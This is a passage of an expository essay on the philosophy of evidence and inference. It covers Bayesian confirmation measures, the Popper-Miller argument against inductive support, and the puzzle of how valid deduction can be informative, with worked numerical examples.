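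These results come from one simple game in which the two hypotheses started out equally probable. Two studies by Tommaso Mastropasqua extend them a little by using uncertain evidence, presented with a stated probability or as an ambiguous picture. People's judgements again correlated highly with two Bayesian measures.

Even perfect data of this kind could not show which measure people ought to use, since people can be consistently wrong. The measure in third place, proposed by the philosopher Robert Nozick, fits almost as well as L but breaks the final probability condition, which nearly everyone in the debate accepts. Formality also fails to describe how people judge confirmation. *Determinants of Confirmation* (Tentori, Crupi and Osherson 2007) found that people's judgements sometimes depend on more than the probabilities of E and H. *Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation*,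 by the same researchers, reported that it also matters how probable those probabilities are. If experiments decided the matter, we would have to reject every measure discussed here, because they all assume formality.

The data still matter, because arguments for the conditions often rest on claims about what seems obvious. Eells and Fitelson's case against R, for example, would be weaker if most people did not find the seven of spades stronger evidence for "black" than "black" is for the seven of spades. Osherson and other psychologists found in 1990 that people generally do not treat such an argument and its reverse as equally strong.

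### Different measures for different questions

Pluralists think that different measures are suited to different questions. For example, L measures how well the evidence discriminates between H and not-H, while R measures how much more probable the evidence is assuming H than without that assumption.

Alan Hájek and James Joyce's survey *Confirmation* (2008) defends pluralism with the example of a town of 990 Baptists, 2 Catholics and 8 Buddhists. Ellen is a randomly chosen resident, and H is the hypothesis that she is not a Buddhist. Learning that she is a Baptist, or that she is a Catholic, would raise the probability of H from 0.992 to 1, so D, R, L and Z give the two pieces of evidence equal scores. But learning that she is not a Baptist would lower the probability of H to 0.2, while learning that she is not a Catholic would hardly change it. S, the measure that Eells and Fitelson rejected,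 therefore gives 0.8 for "Baptist" and 0.008 for "Catholic". Hájek and Joyce call what S measures probative evidence, which is how much our confidence in H depends on whether E is true.

They also mention two doctors who disagree about whether a patient has a throat infection. A positive test will change one doctor's opinion much more than the other's, yet they can agree about its value as evidence. Hájek and Joyce again take this value to be probative. S doesn't capture the agreement, because it depends on the prior probability. With the breast cancer test, S is 0.09 for a doctor who starts at 1 per cent and 0.81 for one who starts at 50 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 10 for both, so here the doctors agree on L.

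Pluralists can still reject a measure as unsuitable for a given purpose. Roche accepts that evidence can increase a probability in several ways, but argues that L measures none of them. Pluralists may also have to give up more than the search for a single best measure. In the town example, "Baptist" and "Catholic" leave H equally probable, so the final probability condition requires them to support H equally, but S assigns them different degrees of support. Anyone who accepts S as a measure of support must therefore treat the condition as true of only one kind of support.

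## The argument that evidence gives no inductive support

Everyone who proposes a measure of confirmation assumes that evidence supports a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability. In *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, published in *Nature*, Karl Popper and the philosopher David Miller (1983) accepted that evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability. But they argued that the rise is never inductive support, meaning support for something beyond what the evidence entails.

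### Splitting a hypothesis in two

They used the difference measure, so the support that E gives H is P(H|E) − P(H). Their argument has five steps:

1. H is equivalent to "H or E" together with "H or not-E".
2. E entails "H or E", so E's support for that part is deductive.
3. "H or not-E" is all of H that goes beyond E.
4. The change that E makes to the probability of H is the sum of the changes it makes to the probabilities of these two parts.
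5. E never raises the probability of "H or not-E", and nearly always lowers it.

They concluded that "all probabilistic support is purely deductive". If E has any inductive bearing on H, it counts against H.

Step 1 is a matter of logic. If H is true, both parts are true. If H is false, one part is true only if E is true and the other only if E is false, so they cannot both be true.

Step 4 follows from a rule that holds for any two statements X and Y: P(X) + P(Y) = P(X and Y) + P(X or Y). Let X be "H or E" and Y be "H or not-E". Then "X and Y" is H, and "X or Y" is certain, because E must be either true or false. So the probabilities of the two parts add up to P(H) + 1 before we learn E and to P(H|E) + 1 afterwards. The total changes by P(H|E) − P(H), which is the change in the probability of H.

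For step 5, "H or not-E" is false only if E is true and H is false, so it starts with a probability of 1 − P(E)(1 − P(H|E)). Once we know E, it is true only if H is, so its probability becomes P(H|E). The change is

P(H|E) − 1 + P(E)(1 − P(H|E)) = −(1 − P(H|E))(1 − P(E))

Neither bracket on the right can be negative, so the change is never positive. It is zero only if E proves H or was already certain.

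In an example from *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022), H is "my coin has heads on both sides" and E is that the coin lands heads on a single toss. Suppose the coin has a 0.2 probability of being two-headed, a 0.2 probability of being two-tailed and a 0.6 probability of being ordinary. Then P(E) is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. H entails E, so "H or E" is the same claim as E.

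| Claim | Probability before E | Probability after E | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| H or E | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| H or not-E | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

Popper and Miller would say that the two-headed hypothesis gains only because it includes the result of the toss, which we have now seen.

### Is the gain purely deductive?

Ellery Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, attacks step 2 with two cases in which the logical relations between H and E are the same. In both, learning E lowers the probability of "H or not-E" from 0.8 to 0.6. In the first case, H rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and "H or E" rises from 0.7 to 1. In the second, H falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and "H or E" rises from 0.9 to 1. "H or E" becomes certain because E entails it, but how far it rises depends on how probable it was before. Eells concludes that the size of the rise is inductive.

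This seems right, but Popper and Miller could drop the word "deductive" and keep most of their result. The only part of H that gains probability is still one that E entails, and people want induction to give reasons to believe things that E does not entail.

Step 2 also has an odd consequence when the evidence refutes the hypothesis. Heads proves that the coin is not two-tailed. Yet the probability that "the coin is two-tailed or the toss landed heads" rises from 0.7 to 1, so heads would give deductive support to the hypothesis it refutes. Townsend objected to this notion of support in *Partly Deductive Support in The Popper-Miller Argument* (1989). Good also thought, in *A Suspicious Feature of the Popper/Miller Argument* (1990), that applying the argument to unfavourable evidence gave a seemingly absurd result.

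Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* defends Popper and Miller on this point, because part of a refuted theory can survive. Suppose H is Euclid's geometry and E is the claim that its parallel postulate is false but its other axioms are true. E refutes H, but "H or E" is equivalent to the other axioms, which we should keep. On this view, the mistake is in step 3.

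### What goes beyond the evidence

Popper and Miller had two reasons for step 3. First, "H or not-E" is equivalent to "if E then H", which is the weakest claim that yields H when added to E. Second, "H or not-E" has no content in common with E. Any claim that followed from each of them separately would be true whether or not E were true, so it would be a logical truth.

However, most consequences of H follow from neither part alone. If the coin is two-headed, the next toss will land heads. E does not entail this, so it goes beyond E. But "H or not-E" does not entail it either, since an ordinary coin could land tails twice. Similarly, proving Pythagoras's theorem in geometry takes both the parallel postulate and the other axioms.

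The evidence can raise the probability of these missing consequences. Before the first toss, the probability that the second toss will land heads is 0.5. After the first toss lands heads, the coin is two-headed with probability 0.4 and ordinary with probability 0.6, so the probability that the second toss will land heads is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

Richard Jeffrey rejected step 3 in a letter to *Nature* in 1984, and other critics pointed out that we can divide H differently. For example, "the coin is two-headed" is equivalent to "the coin has a head on at least one side" together with "its two sides are the same". E entails the first part, so its probability rises from 0.8 to 1, while the probability of the second stays at 0.4. These changes also add up to 0.2, but now E does not count against the rest of H. If we had given a two-tailed coin a probability of only 0.1 and an ordinary coin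 0.7, heads would have raised the probability that the sides are the same from 0.3 to 0.36.

Michael Redhead noticed in 1985 that the result depends on the general fact that evidence can support a claim without supporting everything the claim entails. Learning that the die had landed on an even number, for example, supported "six" but counted against "six or an odd number", which is "H or not-E" if H is "six" and E is "even".

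*The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* takes this further. Suppose that support for H is the sum of the support for a part that E entails and the support for the rest. If the rest gains anything, the part that E entails must gain less than H does. So anyone who insists that a consequence of H always gains more than H has ruled out inductive support in advance, whatever measure they use. There is no good reason to insist on this. When a two-tailed coin had a probability of only 0.1, the claim that the coin has a head on at least one side, which follows from H, started at 0.9 and could rise by only 0.1, while H rose by 0.16.

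A more direct reply uses the notion of content parts. H entails "the coin is two-headed or the first toss landed tails", but H would still entail the sentence if we replaced "the first toss landed tails" with any other claim. The sentence is therefore a consequence of H but not a content part of it, and the fall in its probability does not show that E counts against anything H is about.

Gemes, in *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation*, shows what happens if we count such consequences as parts. "All ravens are black" entails "all ravens are black or this is a white raven". If that were part of the generalisation, seeing a white raven would prove part of it, and seeing a black one would count against that part. Newton's theory would also share content with any crackpot theory, since both entail that at least one of them is true.

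### Popper and Miller's answer

In a longer paper in 1987, Popper and Miller accepted that E can raise the probability of consequences that neither part entails, but replied that each of these consequences still overlaps with E. For example, the prediction that the next toss will land heads is equivalent to "at least one of the two tosses lands heads" together with "if the first toss lands heads, so does the next". When the first toss lands heads, the probability of the "at least one" statement rises from 0.65 to 1, and that of the "if" statement falls from 0.85 to 0.7. So the prediction's gain of 0.2 is again a gain for something E entails, reduced by a loss for the rest.

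The arithmetic is correct, but they count support as inductive only if E supports a claim that shares no consequences with E except logical truths. Such a claim must be true whenever E is false. Learning that E is true rules out those cases, so it can never make the claim more probable. No ordinary prediction is like this, since tails on the first toss does not guarantee heads on the next. The requirement therefore excludes everything that people have meant by inductive support.

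They also had an argument that does not rely on step 3. Once we know E, "H or not-E" is true exactly when H is, and they thought that inductive support could hardly differ between claims that are equivalent given E. The philosopher Isaac Levi held a similar principle. But "the two sides are the same" is also equivalent to H once we have seen heads. Its probability did not change, while that of H rose by 0.2 and that of "H or not-E" fell by 0.3. Levi took such differences to show that changes in probability do not measure inductive support. One could instead reject the principle. All three claims end at 0.4 because they are equivalent given E, but they started at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7, so the evidence changed their probabilities by different amounts.

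Finally, Popper and Miller challenged their critics to find a better definition of the content of H that goes beyond E. Miller called this "a problem for those who believe in induction, not for us". In *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism* (2014), he adds that their definition was not original and that few people complained about it until it threatened probabilistic inductive logic. He admits that some theories have infinitely many axioms that no finite list can replace, and that there may then be no weakest claim that takes us from one theory to a stronger one. But the definition always works if the weaker theory has finitely many axioms, so this difficulty does not affect ordinary reports of evidence.

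Howson and Franklin reported in 1994 that philosophers had "almost uniformly rejected" step 3. Some philosophers still disagree. According to PhilArchive's summary, Guillaume Rochefort-Maranda argued in a 2004 article that the main criticisms do not succeed. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) describes the argument as disputed but maintains that there is good reason to doubt that probability theory solves the problem of induction.

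### What we gain by confirming a law

The critics showed that evidence can support claims about untested cases. Gemes points out that evidence may support a hypothesis about such cases without supporting every claim the hypothesis implies about them. In his example, June wants to know whether her daughters Laura and Sophie have both passed an exam. Her secretary remembers only that either Laura passed or Sophie failed. Suppose each daughter independently had a probability of 1/2 of passing. The secretary's report raises the probability that both passed from 1/4 to 1/3, but it lowers the probability that Sophie passed from 1/2 to 1/3.

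"Both passed" entails the report, so the report is a successful deduced prediction. It supports "both passed" as a whole but counts against "Sophie passed". The reply to Popper and Miller does not help here, because "Sophie passed" is a content part of "both passed".

Gemes therefore distinguishes two ways in which evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability. Evidence "cuts content" when it entails a content part of the hypothesis and so leaves less of it to check. It "really confirms" the hypothesis only if it raises the probability of the hypothesis and of every content part. Schurz later developed this idea into his account of genuine confirmation.

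A black raven is better evidence than a white shoe that all ravens are black. The usual explanation is that each raven we check covers a larger share of the possible exceptions than each non-black thing does. Gemes thinks that people who give this explanation confuse ruling out exceptions with inductive support. Popper could accept the explanation, since it involves only the exceptions we have ruled out. Someone who believes in induction thinks that a black raven also makes it more probable that other ravens are black. Gemes does not claim to prove that it does, which he says would mean solving Hume's problem.

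His standard is too strict for large theories. For example, experiments can support quantum mechanics without bearing on its equation for how systems change over time. He responds by asking which parts of a theory the evidence confirms, instead of expecting it to confirm them all.

The rules of probability do not determine when evidence supports claims about untested cases. *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) restates another of Popper's arguments, about rival generalisations that both entail the evidence. The hypotheses "this coin always lands heads" and "it lands heads the first time and tails ever after" both entail that the first toss lands heads. Seeing heads multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, as with the two hypotheses about emeralds, so the ratio of their probabilities does not change, a result Popper called "shattering".

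It does show that the first toss cannot favour either of these hypotheses over the other. But the toss can still be evidence about the next one. In the earlier example, heads made the next toss more likely to land heads because it ruled out a two-tailed coin and made a two-headed one more probable. This depended on our starting probabilities, in which both tosses came from the same unchanging coin.

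Without such a connection between cases, confirming a law gives us much less, as with the swans whose colours were like separate coin tosses. Gemes imagines seeing that Jane, one of the people in a room, is wearing a dress. Suppose there are four people in the room, and we think each has a 1/2 probability of wearing a dress, whatever the others are wearing. Seeing Jane's dress raises the probability that everyone is wearing one from 1/16 to 1/8, and seeing two more dresses raises it to 1/2. That is now just the probability that the fourth person is wearing a dress, which was 1/2 from the start, so we have learned nothing about that person.

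## How a valid deduction can teach anything

A valid deduction never goes beyond its premises, so it seems to offer nothing to anyone who already accepts them. Duncombe, in *The Scandal of Deduction and Aristotle's Method for Discovering Syllogisms*, states the puzzle as an argument:

1. If a deduction is valid, its conclusion is not new.
2. If the conclusion of a deduction is not new, the deduction is not useful.
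3. So if a deduction is valid, it is not useful.

This argument is valid, but its conclusion is false. Galle used Le Verrier's calculations to decide where to point his telescope, and mathematicians discover most of what they know by proving it. So at least one of the premises must be false, unless "new" means something different in each.

The best-known early version of the puzzle is in Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843). Mill discusses the argument that all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, and therefore Socrates is mortal. He pointed out that anyone who says that all men are mortal has already affirmed that Socrates is, even if they have never thought of him. As a proof, the argument therefore begs the question, meaning that it assumes what it sets out to prove. Mill still saw a use for such arguments. He thought that the real inference runs from the deaths we know about to further deaths,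 and that "all men are mortal" is a convenient record of that inference. On his view, the new knowledge comes from induction, and deduction is a way of interpreting such records correctly.

Mill's charge is strongest when we have established a general statement by checking every case. If we have opened ten drawers and found them all empty, we learn nothing by deducing that the third is empty. But we often have good reason to believe a general statement without having checked the case in question. For example, we can prove that a number is a multiple of 3 whenever its digits add up to a multiple of 3, without having thought about 732.

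This answers the charge of begging the question, but the rule about digits covers 732, so the conclusion still seems to be contained in the premises. In 1934 Morris Raphael Cohen and Ernest Nagel stated this wider problem, which they called the paradox of inference. An inference is valid only if its premises contain the conclusion, and useful only if the conclusion is new. A conclusion cannot be both contained in the premises and new, so inferences "cannot be both valid and useful".

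### How much information a conclusion carries

"Contain" is a metaphor here, since nobody finds Pythagoras's theorem written inside Euclid's axioms. In the early 1950s Carnap and the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the idea an exact meaning. They measured the information in a statement by the possibilities it rules out, which philosophers call its semantic information. The less probable a statement is, the more it rules out and the more information it carries:

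inf(p) = −log₂ P(p)

The logarithm here is to base 2 instead of 10, so each bit of information halves the possibilities that remain. A statement with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/4 carries 2 bits.

Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin twice. Let p be "the first toss landed heads" and q be "the second toss landed heads". The four possible outcomes are equally probable. We learn that at least one toss landed heads ("p or q") and that the first did not ("not p"), and deduce q.

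| Statement | Cases it leaves open | Probability | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| p or q | 3 of 4 | 3/4 | 0.415 bits |
| not p | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| both premises together | 1 of 4 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| q | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| q, given both premises | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

(The premises carry 2 bits together, not 1.415, because they are not independent. Once we know that at least one toss landed heads, "not p" leaves only one case out of three, which is worth 1.585 bits.)

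Learning q gives 1 bit of information to someone who knows nothing about the tosses, but none to someone who has both premises, because the premises leave only one case and q is true in it.

The same holds for every valid deduction. Let X be all the premises together and Q the conclusion. If X entails Q, then Q is true whenever X is, so P(Q|X) is 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so Q adds 0 bits to X. The statement "if X then Q" is also true in every case, so its probability is 1 and it carries no information. By this measure, the discovery that Pythagoras's theorem follows from Euclid's axioms gives no more information than the remark that it is either raining or not raining.

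At the other extreme, a contradiction rules out every case, so its probability is 0 and its information is infinite. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this result. As D'Agostino and Floridi (2008) explain in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, the measure does not indicate whether a statement is true, and in Bar-Hillel and Carnap's words a contradiction is "too informative to be true".

The result about valid deductions is harder to accept. Hintikka used the phrase "scandal of deduction" in reply to the philosopher C. D. Broad, who had called the unsolved problems of induction a scandal of philosophy. Hintikka wrote in the 1970s that any clever first-year student can expose the scandal of deduction by asking how deduction gives us new information if logical truths have no content.

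The measure correctly implies that deducing q does not rule out any way the tosses might have gone. So the first premise of Duncombe's argument is true if "new" means "ruling out further possibilities". But the second premise then means that a deduction can offer nothing else worth having, which is much less obvious. That would be true for a logically omniscient person, an idealised reasoner who is certain of every logical truth and so sees at once everything the premises entail, but no real person is like this.

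Some philosophers have revised the measure so that difficult deductions score more than zero. Others keep the measure and look at what a person gains by making the deduction.

### Making explicit what we already accepted

Cohen and Nagel's own answer was that the novelty is psychological, because a conclusion can surprise us without adding anything to the premises. Hempel developed this view in 1945, writing that deduction shows us what we committed ourselves to when we accepted the premises. Pythagoras's theorem adds nothing objectively new to Euclid's axioms, but it may be new to us because we were not aware that the axioms implied it.

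Hintikka objected that this turns logic and mathematics into a kind of therapy for the mental blocks that stop us from seeing what is in front of our eyes. Dummett thought that if accepting the axioms already gave us knowledge of all the theorems, mathematics would be merely a matter of "getting things down on paper".

A defender of Hempel can say that we already believed the theorems implicitly. If this means only that our beliefs entail them, it repeats that the deduction is valid. If it means that we were disposed to agree with them, it is often false. For example, astronomers who trusted Laplace's calculation denied that Newton's theory and a steadily rotating Earth left half of the Moon's acceleration unexplained. If people implicitly believe everything their beliefs entail, these astronomers implicitly believed what they denied, and Adams only reminded them of it.

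Wittgenstein thought that deduced conclusions seem new because of our notation. In a suitable notation, he wrote, we could recognise what follows from what "by mere inspection". For statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if", a truth table comes close to this. It lists every combination of truth and falsity, which takes four rows for the two coin tosses, and we can check whether the conclusion is true in every row where all the premises are true.

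D'Agostino and Floridi reply that this works only for small problems. Each new basic statement doubles the number of rows, so an argument with 100 of them needs about 10³⁰ rows. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would take some 40 trillion years. Quicker methods solve many such problems, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though nobody has proved it. For arguments that also use "all" and "some", no mechanical method can settle every case, however much time it has.

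Any person or computer has to do work to find out what follows from a large set of premises, whereas surprise depends on a particular person's expectations. So it is misleading to call the novelty of a deduced conclusion merely psychological.

### The bridges of Königsberg

Dummett wanted rules of inference to be both valid and fruitful. For a rule to be both, recognising the premises as true must make it possible to recognise the conclusion as true, but there must be times when we haven't yet done so. To describe this gap, he distinguished direct from indirect ways of verifying a statement.

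A direct verification follows the way the statement is built. To verify "6 is even and a multiple of 3" directly, we check that 6 is even and then that it is a multiple of 3. Any other route is indirect. For example, we can directly verify that 732 is a multiple of 3 by dividing it, which gives 244. Or we can add the digits and get 12. The second method works because

732 = 7 × 100 + 3 × 10 + 2 = (7 × 99 + 3 × 9) + (7 + 3 + 2)

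The first bracket is a multiple of 3 whatever the digits are, so the whole number is a multiple of 3 if its digit sum is.

Dummett's favourite example was Königsberg, where seven bridges joined four areas of land. Suppose we know that a woman crossed every bridge in one unbroken walk. It follows that she crossed at least one bridge twice. To verify this directly, somebody would have to follow her and count her crossings.

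The eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler proved, without watching anyone try, that no walk could cross each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once. A walker who enters an area must leave it again, unless the walk ends there. So if she crosses every bridge exactly once, the bridges of each area pair off into ways in and ways out, except in the areas where she starts and finishes. But one area of Königsberg had five bridges and the other three had three each. All four numbers are odd, and a walk has only two ends, so no such walk was possible. Without the proof, one could find this out by checking all 5,040 orders in which to cross the seven bridges once each.

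Pinto, whose paper describes and criticises Dummett's view, imagines a detector on every bridge in Königsberg that registers that somebody has crossed but not how often. Together with a device that checks that the walk was unbroken, the detectors could verify the premise that a walker crossed every bridge in one unbroken walk. They could not directly verify the conclusion that she crossed some bridge twice, because they don't count crossings. With Euler's proof, the same readings establish that conclusion.

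On Dummett's account, the deduction is legitimate because the proof gives us a method for turning sufficiently detailed observations of the walk into a direct verification that she repeated a bridge. It is useful because we can draw that conclusion even if nobody made those observations. The account requires a distinction between being true and being recognised as true. If a statement became true only when somebody verified it, a valid deduction could not take us from truths we have verified to one we have not.

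Dummett also had to explain why we should trust rules of inference at all. He proposed that the grounds on which we assert a kind of statement should be in harmony with the consequences we draw from it. "And" meets this requirement, because we assert "A and B" when we have verified both A and B, and the only consequences we draw from it are A and B. The philosopher Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", that violates it. The rules for "tonk" let us assert "A tonk B" if A is true, and then deduce B. We could then prove anything, including statements that direct verification had shown to be false.

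Harmony is harder to test outside mathematics. Pinto points out that our grounds for everyday statements are seldom conclusive, so if two methods of checking disagree, we can blame the way someone applied one of them instead of the rule of inference.

Another difficulty is that some observations are no longer possible. If the woman has gone home and nobody watched her, no one can now verify directly that she repeated a bridge. Dummett has to say that somebody could have done so. Onishi's *Usefulness of Deduction and Proof-theoretic semantics* suggests an alternative that doesn't depend on what somebody could have observed. A deduction is valid if verifying the premises excludes any falsification of the conclusion. Once we know that she crossed every bridge, we know that no evidence will ever show that she crossed each of them just once. This is worth knowing even if nobody can now check the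 conclusion directly.

Dummett held that every deduction is at least slightly fruitful, because he thought a long proof could not teach us anything if none of its steps did. But a proof can be hard to find even when each step is easy, just as a maze can be hard to get through even though each turn is easy to make.

Pinto mainly objects that Dummett's explanation of deduction's usefulness depends entirely on our limitations. The possibility of the new method was already there in our language, and Euler only noticed it. A being who could see all these connections at once would have no use for deduction. So Pinto thinks Dummett's explanation is little better than saying that a chain of trivial steps can have a surprising result.

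This is true, but it does not obviously count against Dummett. Doors with windows are useful to us even though a being that could see through walls would have no use for them. The objection succeeds only if deduction must also add something for a being who misses nothing, and the measure of semantic information gives some reason to think it cannot.

### A reason for each step

A different answer is that deduction gives us reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011), someone asked how they know that Abraham Lincoln was tall will mention books and photographs. The usual logic of knowledge leaves out such reasons. It defines knowing that Lincoln was tall as his being tall in every situation compatible with what one knows. Justification logic adds the reasons, and writes t : φ for "t is a reason for φ".

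If s is a reason for "if φ then ψ" and t is a reason for φ, then the combined reason s·t is a reason for ψ. In the coin example, a friend who saw both tosses tells us that at least one landed heads, which is equivalent to "if not p then q". Her testimony is s, and our observation that the first toss landed tails is t. Neither s nor t is a reason for q on its own, but s·t is. The deduction therefore gives us a new reason for q, even though q adds 0 bits to the premises.

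Nuñez Hernández and Hernández-Quiroz (2024), in *Justification Logic and the Epistemic Contribution of Deduction*, use this notation to show what a deduction contributes. Many logics of knowledge simply assume that people know every logical truth. Theirs begins with three kinds of axiom, devised by the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, and people have to derive the rest. One of their examples starts from a reason x for p and a reason y for "if q, then if p then r". The axioms it uses have their own labels, c₁ and c₂:

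1. x : p
2. y : if q, then if p then r
3. c₁·x : if q then p, because c₁ supports "if p, then if q then p"
4. c₂·y : if "if q then p" is true, then "if q then r" is true, because c₂ supports the step from line 2
5. [c₂·y]·[c₁·x] : if q then r

The label in the last line records the whole derivation, including which premises and axioms the conclusion rests on and how they fit together. Nuñez Hernández and Hernández-Quiroz think that we gain this justification from the deduction, and that counting the steps would not capture the gain. They also prove that a statement is a theorem of ordinary propositional logic exactly when some label justifies it.

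That result is a problem if we want to use the logic to describe what a particular person knows. Every theorem has a justifying label, whether or not anyone has worked it out. Similarly, the rule for combining reasons makes s·t a reason for the conclusion whenever s and t are reasons for the premises, even if nobody has put them together. The formulas alone therefore don't distinguish a person who has made the deduction from one who merely could. Nuñez Hernández and Hernández-Quiroz add this distinction by saying that a logical truth does not count as knowledge until somebody has proved it. Deduction adds to knowledge by constructing the justification, which the notation records.

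### When the conclusion is not new

A new reason can be worth having even for a conclusion we already believe. Duncombe finds this view in Aristotle and argues that modern philosophers overlooked it. Hempel and Hintikka both looked for some sense in which the conclusion of a valid deduction is new, so they took for granted the puzzle's second premise, that a deduction must have a new conclusion to be useful.

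In the *Prior Analytics*, Aristotle describes a method that starts from a conclusion and finds an argument for it. Suppose we want to show that every biologist is a scholar. We list what every biologist is: rational, human, a scientist. Then we list groups whose members are all scholars: geneticists, physicists, scientists. "Scientist" is on both lists, so it links biologists to scholars. Every biologist is a scientist and every scientist is a scholar, so every biologist is a scholar. The conclusion cannot surprise the person who makes this deduction, because they chose it at the start.

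Duncombe describes four uses for such arguments:

- They can make us certain of something that we only believed.
- They can help us understand it. We may know that ten is a product of prime numbers, and understand it better when we deduce it from the fact that every whole number above one is either prime or a product of primes.
- They can win debates. In the game that Aristotle describes in the *Topics*, one player asserts something, such as that knowledge and perception are the same, and the other has to make him admit the opposite by asking questions. Both know from the start what the conclusion must be. The questioner needs premises that the other player will grant, for example that we know what we remember but do not perceive it.
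- They can teach. A pupil may have taken it on trust that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, and a proof shows her why they do.

These examples refute the second premise as it stands. But in each of them somebody gains something they lacked, such as certainty, an explanation or an opponent's admission. So we can restate the puzzle by asking how a valid deduction can give us anything we did not have before. The examples also do not cover Le Verrier, who did not know where the planet was until he calculated its position. Duncombe accepts that Aristotle sometimes calls a deduction useful because its conclusion is new to somebody.

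### What someone does in drawing an inference

The logician Dag Prawitz thinks the puzzle arises partly because logicians have defined validity too loosely. They usually call an inference valid if the conclusion is a logical consequence of the premises. Prawitz (2024) points out in *The Validity of Inference and Argument* that if this were enough, no proof would ever need more than one step. We could write down the axioms of geometry, then "therefore", then Pythagoras's theorem. Nobody would accept this as a proof, although the axioms entail the theorem. Prawitz would call such an inference sound and keep "valid" for inferences that also make the conclusion evident. He finds a forerunner in Aristotle's "perfect" syllogism, which needs nothing beyond its premises to make the conclusion evident.

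By "evident" he does not mean obvious to a particular person. An inference is an act whose aim is to provide a ground for the conclusion, and a valid inference achieves that aim whoever performs it. In Prawitz's *To Explain Deduction* (2017), to infer is to operate on the grounds for the premises to obtain a ground for the conclusion. For example, if we have a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and we also have a proof of A, we can apply the method to obtain a proof of B. Until we apply it, we have everything we need for a proof of B, but we do not have the proof.

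This partly answers Pinto's objection. A being without our limitations might apply every such method instantly, but it would still have to apply them, so deduction would be useful to it even though it took no effort. Pinto could reply that such a being might grasp everything at once without performing any operation. Prawitz's account gives us no reason to think this is impossible, and implies only that such a being would not be inferring anything.

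Someone who has grounds for the premises and then comes to believe the conclusion has not necessarily inferred it either. An astronomer might accept all of Le Verrier's premises, dream about a planet at a longitude of 326° and wake up convinced that it was there. The premises entail something close to what he believes, but he has not inferred it. In *Deductive Inference and Mental Agency*, Peacocke (2026) holds that a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion in order to infer it. On his account, someone makes a deductive inference when a relation between the contents of thoughts is properly coordinated with a relation between mental actions.

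It is hard to explain what it means to take premises to support a conclusion. Lewis Carroll illustrated the difficulty in an 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts A and accepts "if A then B", but asks why it should accept B. Achilles persuades it to add another premise, "if A is true, and if A then B, then B is true". The tortoise accepts this too and asks the same question again. If taking the premises to support the conclusion were just believing one more premise, nobody would ever reach a conclusion. At some point the thinker has to draw the conclusion, which is one reason to describe inference as an action.

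According to Cozzo (2024), in *Dummett, Analytic and Synthetic Deductions*, Dummett's work also offers a way to tell which deductions can extend our knowledge. We recognise some as valid just by grasping the concepts involved, as when we deduce A from "A and B". To recognise others as valid, we have to go beyond the concepts, and these can teach us something. Euler's proof seems to be of this second kind, since a person can understand what it is to cross a bridge twice without thinking of counting the bridges in each area. On Cozzo's reading of Dummett, the boundary between the two kinds varies with what we think it takes to understand a word, so two philosophers who agree that a deduction is valid may still disagree about whether it can teach us anything.

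## Measures of the information that a deduction adds

The usual measure of semantic information gives every valid deduction 0 bits, because the conclusion never rules out a possibility that the premises left open. Hintikka tried to improve on this measure by counting a contradictory situation as possible for someone who hasn't noticed the contradiction, so that a deduction can rule it out.

### Surface information and depth information

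Hintikka worked with descriptions of the world that have limited detail, which he called constituents. Sagüillo (2014), in *Hintikka on Information and Deduction*, explains that each constituent describes a kind of world, whereas each of Carnap's descriptions picked out a single world. A constituent's level of detail depends on its depth, the number of individuals it considers in relation to one another. "Everyone sleeps" has depth 1, "everyone trusts someone" has depth 2, and "everyone trusts someone who trusts someone" has depth 3.

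Suppose that we describe a village using only the relation of trust. At depth 1 we consider the villagers one at a time, so we can record only whether there are people who trust themselves and people who don't. At depth 2 we also compare each villager with everyone in the village. For a villager called Ann, people fall into eight sorts, depending on whether she trusts them, whether they trust her, and whether they trust themselves. There are 2⁸ = 256 possibilities for which of these sorts exist, and this doubles to 512 kinds of villager when we include whether Ann trusts herself. A description of depth 2 specifies which of those kinds the village contains, so there are 2⁵¹² descriptions, a number with 155 digits. At depth 3 the number of descriptions is 2 raised to a power that itself has about ten billion digits.

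Many of these descriptions are contradictory. Hintikka called the openly contradictory ones trivially inconsistent. For example, a description of depth 3 might include the claims that everyone in the village trusts somebody and that Ann trusts only Bob, who trusts nobody.

Other contradictions are hidden because they appear only when we consider together people we described separately. "Somebody trusts everybody" and "there is somebody whom nobody trusts" sound compatible until we ask whether Ann, who trusts everybody, trusts Bob, whom nobody trusts. That contradiction is easy to find, but others appear only after we add many more layers of detail.

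In principle this gives a method of deduction. To show that "everyone trusts someone" entails "everyone trusts someone who trusts someone", we would list the descriptions of depth 3 that make the premise true and cross out the openly contradictory ones. This would remove those in which Ann trusts only people who trust nobody. The conclusion is true in all the remaining descriptions.

Surface information is the information in a statement when we count every description that is not openly contradictory at a given depth. Suppose, for example, that eight such descriptions remain and we treat them as equally probable. The premise is true in four of them, and the conclusion is true in three of those four. The conclusion therefore has a probability of 3/4 given the premise, so learning it would give us 0.415 bits. Adding more detail then shows that the one description in which the premise is true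 and the conclusion is false is contradictory. The conclusion therefore follows from the premise, and working this out has gained us 0.415 bits of surface information.

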